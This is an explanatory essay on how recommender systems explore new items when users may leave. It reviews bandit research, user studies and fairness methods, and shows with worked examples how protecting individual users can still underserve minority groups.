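Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, show that a platform can gain nothing from probing an individual user's limit. In their model, the platform gains from doing more of something, such as sending notifications, until it crosses the user's limit and loses them. Suppose 90% of users accept six notifications a week and 10% accept only two. If each notification is worth one unit, sending six to everyone earns 5.4 units per user per week, compared with 2 for sending two. Starting at two and then raising the number to six would lose the same 10%, because accepting two doesn't show whether a user would accept six.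 The platform can still learn how limits vary by observing many users. In this example, a platform without group labels would knowingly give up the 10% who accept only two.

### How much exploration people tolerate

These models assume some probability that a user leaves after a bad trial, but there is little evidence on what that probability is in practice. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) studied how people react to exploration in a film recommender. Over 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service, which showed them five recommendations in a panel, based on films they had shortlisted. The researchers replaced between zero and five of these recommendations with random films. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, one or two random films had no significant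 effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With more than two, these ratings fell and people interacted with the panel much less.

The study had only about 100 people for each of the six versions of the panel, so it could have missed modest harm. It also measured reactions during a single task rather than whether people came back. The result also depends on the non-random places containing good films. Suppose two of the five places are random and nobody likes the random films. A user who likes four of the usual five films then gets 2.4 good ones on average, while a user who likes only one gets 0.6. An operator therefore can't assume that an underserved minority tolerates as much exploration as the average participant.

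New users may tolerate less exploration than established ones. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* used public data on films and music to look for the level of exploration at which each user stops benefiting from more, and users with short histories reached it earlier. However, the study compared recommendation models that happened to produce more or less varied lists, without changing what users saw. One of its measures was whether a list contained the item the user chose next, so an item the user would have enjoyed but didn't know about counts as a miss. Short histories also give noisy estimates, and because the study sets the limit at the first level where the benefit stops rising, noise alone could make the limit appear early.

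*Exploration on Demand* (2025) found a similar pattern using language models as judges. For users with ten past interactions, the judges preferred lists without exploration in 51.7% or 62.3% of comparisons, depending on the setting. For users with 50, they preferred lists with exploration in 72.7% or 60.8%. This is weak evidence about people, but there is good reason to expect the pattern, since a platform that knows little about someone makes worse guesses about which new items to try.

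In the largest experiment, Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform in India to replace the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, random posts cut the time people spent on the platform by 35%, or about 2.5 hours from a base of nearly 7. They also viewed 14% fewer posts and became more likely to leave.

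The effect depended on what people were used to. Kalra divided users into five groups by how much "toxic" content (abusive posts, many aimed at India's Muslim minority) they saw before the experiment. Those who had seen the most cut their viewing by 23% and reported in a survey that they spent more time on other platforms. Those who had seen the least didn't cut their viewing, even though their feeds changed more than those of people in the middle. So the same amount of exploration can drive away some users and not others, and how much the random feed differs from their usual one doesn't fully predict who reacts.

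Kalra's experiment randomised the whole feed for most of a year, so it gives an idea of the harm from extreme exploration. The platform normally randomises only a small share of posts, which may do little harm if the pattern in Schnabel and colleagues' study holds there. The analysis also leaves out the users most likely to leave after a few bad recommendations, namely those who had viewed fewer than 200 posts in the month before the experiment and those who joined after it began.

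### How protecting each user can harm their group

All this suggests exploring less with users who seem likely to leave. That can be the wrong policy for an underserved minority, whose members may be likely to leave because the platform hasn't found anything they like.

Suppose minority users click on the only item the platform knows for them 30% of the time, and a quarter of them leave after each visit without a click. They then leave after 17.5% of visits and click 1.7 times on average before leaving. A new item has a one-in-five chance of a 60% click rate, and otherwise its rate is 10%. The platform could show it once to each of 100 users. If the item is bad, each trial loses an average of (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.29 clicks, for a total of 29, and about five extra users leave. If the item is good, every later user clicks six times on average instead of 1.7. With 1,000 later users and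 a one-in-five chance that the item is good, the expected gain from those users is about 860 clicks.

A trial on the well-served user at the start of this section lost 2 clicks, seven times as many, although that user left after only 5% of visits. The loss depends on how much the trial adds to the risk of leaving and how much the user would have gained by staying. A rule based only on the risk of leaving would shield minority users from the trial but keep them on a service that soon drives them away.

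Exploring only after a good experience has a similar effect. With the click rates from the first section, the majority clicks in 60% of visits to item A and the minority in 30%. If the platform tries new items only after a click, the minority supplies about 5% of the trials, ignoring departures, even though it makes 10% of the visits. Because minority users click less often, the platform also keeps showing them the item it knows best more often than it does for the majority.

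In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022) model customers who may leave after any product that falls below their tolerance. They prove that no algorithm can keep every customer, because the platform can't satisfy all of them before it knows what they want. For some catalogues, standard bandit algorithms and even a greedy one eventually lose every customer.

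One proposed remedy is to restrict the catalogue before a new customer arrives. The platform uses data on existing customers to estimate how many people would tolerate each product. It then picks the set of products with the highest total of these estimates, provided no two are too different, and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm within that set. In simulations with 100 customers, this doubled the average time customers stayed when half of bad recommendations made people leave, and roughly quadrupled it when all of them did.

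Bastani and colleagues say openly that the restriction works by giving up on people with unusual tastes. They justify this by arguing that such customers are rare and that catering to them could drive away the rest. They judge algorithms by the share of customers served well, so a platform could score 90% despite losing an entire minority. The platform would also collect no data on the products that minority wanted, which makes the learning trap part of the design.

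The assumption that customers with niche tastes threaten everyone else holds only while the platform can't tell them from other customers. If it knows which group each customer belongs to, it could choose a separate set of products for each group. But the data would still come from existing members, who in an underserved group are the people willing to put up with the current service.

### Choosing whom to test, and how often

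A platform can reduce the conflict by running a group's trials on the members least likely to leave. When people also leave for reasons unrelated to recommendations, trials do less harm with patient users, as in the earlier calculation. But long-standing members may like the existing items more than newcomers do, so their reactions could make a needed change look unnecessary.

Platforms could also explore with volunteers, and *Exploration on Demand* proposes letting users control how much exploration they get. But volunteers' clicks may be less informative than they seem. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models people who are still discovering their own tastes and reject a recommendation only if they already know something clearly better. If the platform sees only whether they accept, finding the best item with an error rate of $\delta$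 takes on the order of $1/\delta$ recommendations, compared with about $\log(1/\delta)$ if it also sees how much they enjoyed each item. At a 1% error rate, that is 100 recommendations against 5, ignoring constants. A platform with willing testers should therefore ask them for ratings.

A cap on trials per user is the simplest protection, and Schnabel and colleagues' results support it for the average user. But a cap makes tests take longer. In the earlier example, the test needed 500 views from each group, and the minority made 1,000 visits in ten days. If at most one visit in ten can be a trial, the test takes 50 days for the minority and less than six for the majority. Minority users may leave in the meantime because nobody has found them a better item.

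Caps work better if the operator bases them on how many people a test is expected to drive away. A 500-view test loses about 50 people if each trial adds ten percentage points to the chance of leaving, and about 25 if it adds five. The operator could compare that loss with how many more members would stay if the test succeeded. That may justify fewer trials in a well-served group than in a badly served one, whereas a uniform cap sets the same limit for both.

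Borrowing data from similar groups could avoid some of the trials. Bastani and colleagues do this with individual customers, using data from existing ones to predict what a new one will tolerate. They tested the method on simulated customers based on film ratings. Borrowing data helps least when a minority's needs are unlike anyone else's.

### Guaranteeing a default option

A platform can also promise that nobody will do worse than they would without it. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) formalises this promise for a platform whose options have fixed but unknown rewards. One option is the default, which everyone would choose on their own. Every recommendation must have an expected reward at least as high as the default's, given all the platform knows at the time.

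In their example, the default's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30, the second option's from 0 to 20, and the third option's from 0 to 10. The averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets the default, which reveals its value. What the platform may do next depends on the result:

- If the default is worth 5 or less, it can try either of the others.
- If the default is worth 8, it can't recommend the third option on its own, but it can draw lots between the other two. Giving the second option a 60% chance and the third a 40% chance has an expected reward of exactly 8.
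- If the default is worth more than 10, it can never try anything else.

Suppose that in the middle case the second option turns out to be worth 14. The platform can then explore further by randomizing between the second and third options. It can choose the third with probability up to two-thirds, since (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 14 = 8.

The last case happens about 65% of the time. If the default is worth 12, there is a 38% chance that the second option is better, and the platform will never find out. In the worst case, this loses most of the possible reward. With ten options and rewards from 0 to 10, Bahar and colleagues construct an example in which unrestricted exploration eventually gives users at least 6.3 times as much reward. In more ordinary cases, the loss can be small. They also consider a stricter promise, under which every option in the draw must be at least as good in expectation as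 the default. This can reduce the reward much more.

The mathematics doesn't cover groups or users leaving, and the guarantee could keep service bad for a minority group. In the example with the 30% item, the new item has an expected click rate of 20% and the platform has no better item to mix it with, so it could never try the new item on that group. The guarantee is most useful where the default already suits the group reasonably well and a failed trial could do serious harm.

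### Paying people to stay

Platforms can compensate people for putting up with trials, or pay them to stay, as ride-sharing companies do with driver bonuses. Freund and Hssaine (2021), in *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement*, ask how to do this without favouring some groups. In their model, each type of person has a known probability of leaving after each size of payment. The most profitable approach is to work out who would stay for less and pay them less, but Freund and Hssaine reject this as discriminatory.

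A platform can't prevent this just by drawing everyone's payment from the same distribution in each period. Suppose it pays a high bonus in odd months and a low one in even months, and 100 people of each type join every month. Members of one type always leave after a low bonus and never after a high one. That type then has 100 members in odd months and 200 in even months, so two-thirds of their bonuses are low. If members of another type leave at the same rate whatever the bonus, only half of their bonuses are low.

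Freund and Hssaine therefore also require each type to receive the same mix of payments over time. In a large system, keeping one distribution throughout is nearly optimal, and that distribution needs at most two sizes of payment. The platform has to know in advance how people respond, so the method can't be used to learn who is leaving or why. The method also wouldn't improve the service an underserved group receives. Uber's experiment with $5 coupons suggests that small payments may not buy much loyalty.

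### Groups that can leave

Some methods explore, some let people leave, and some protect groups, but there appears to be no published method that does all three with a guarantee for each group during learning:

| Method | Learns by trying options | Users can leave | Protection for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Until their next visit | None |
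| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None, and it gives up on unusual tastes |
| Bahar and colleagues | Yes | No | None beyond the promise to each user |
| Freund and Hssaine | No | Yes | The same mix of payments over time |
| Blanchard and Goyal | Yes | No | A bound on the worst group's regret |

PF-UCB also assumes that groups keep arriving at the same rate. So does *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), whose regret bounds grow as the smaller group's share falls. In its simulations on some datasets, no method had settled on an answer after 50,000 rounds when that share was very small. At a share of 1%, 50,000 rounds include only about 500 people from the group. If some of them left because of early mistakes, learning would take even longer.

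The closest attempt at a combination is *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023). It estimates how each group's participation responds to a model's quality, then uses control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to choose models that lead to fair participation in the long run. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* has a similar aim but assumes the operator already knows how people respond. Neither limits how many members a group loses while the platform tries options on them to learn what they like.

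Departures are hard to add to an existing group guarantee because ordinary group regret includes only the visits that take place. If a minority loses 0.3 clicks per visit and half of its members leave, its regret grows half as fast. An algorithm that minimises the worst group's regret could therefore appear to improve by driving that group away. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by counting each visit a departed customer would have made as a loss equal to the full value of the best product. Under that definition, no algorithm can guarantee low regret for every customer, so a realistic guarantee would have to limit the share of each group that the platform loses.
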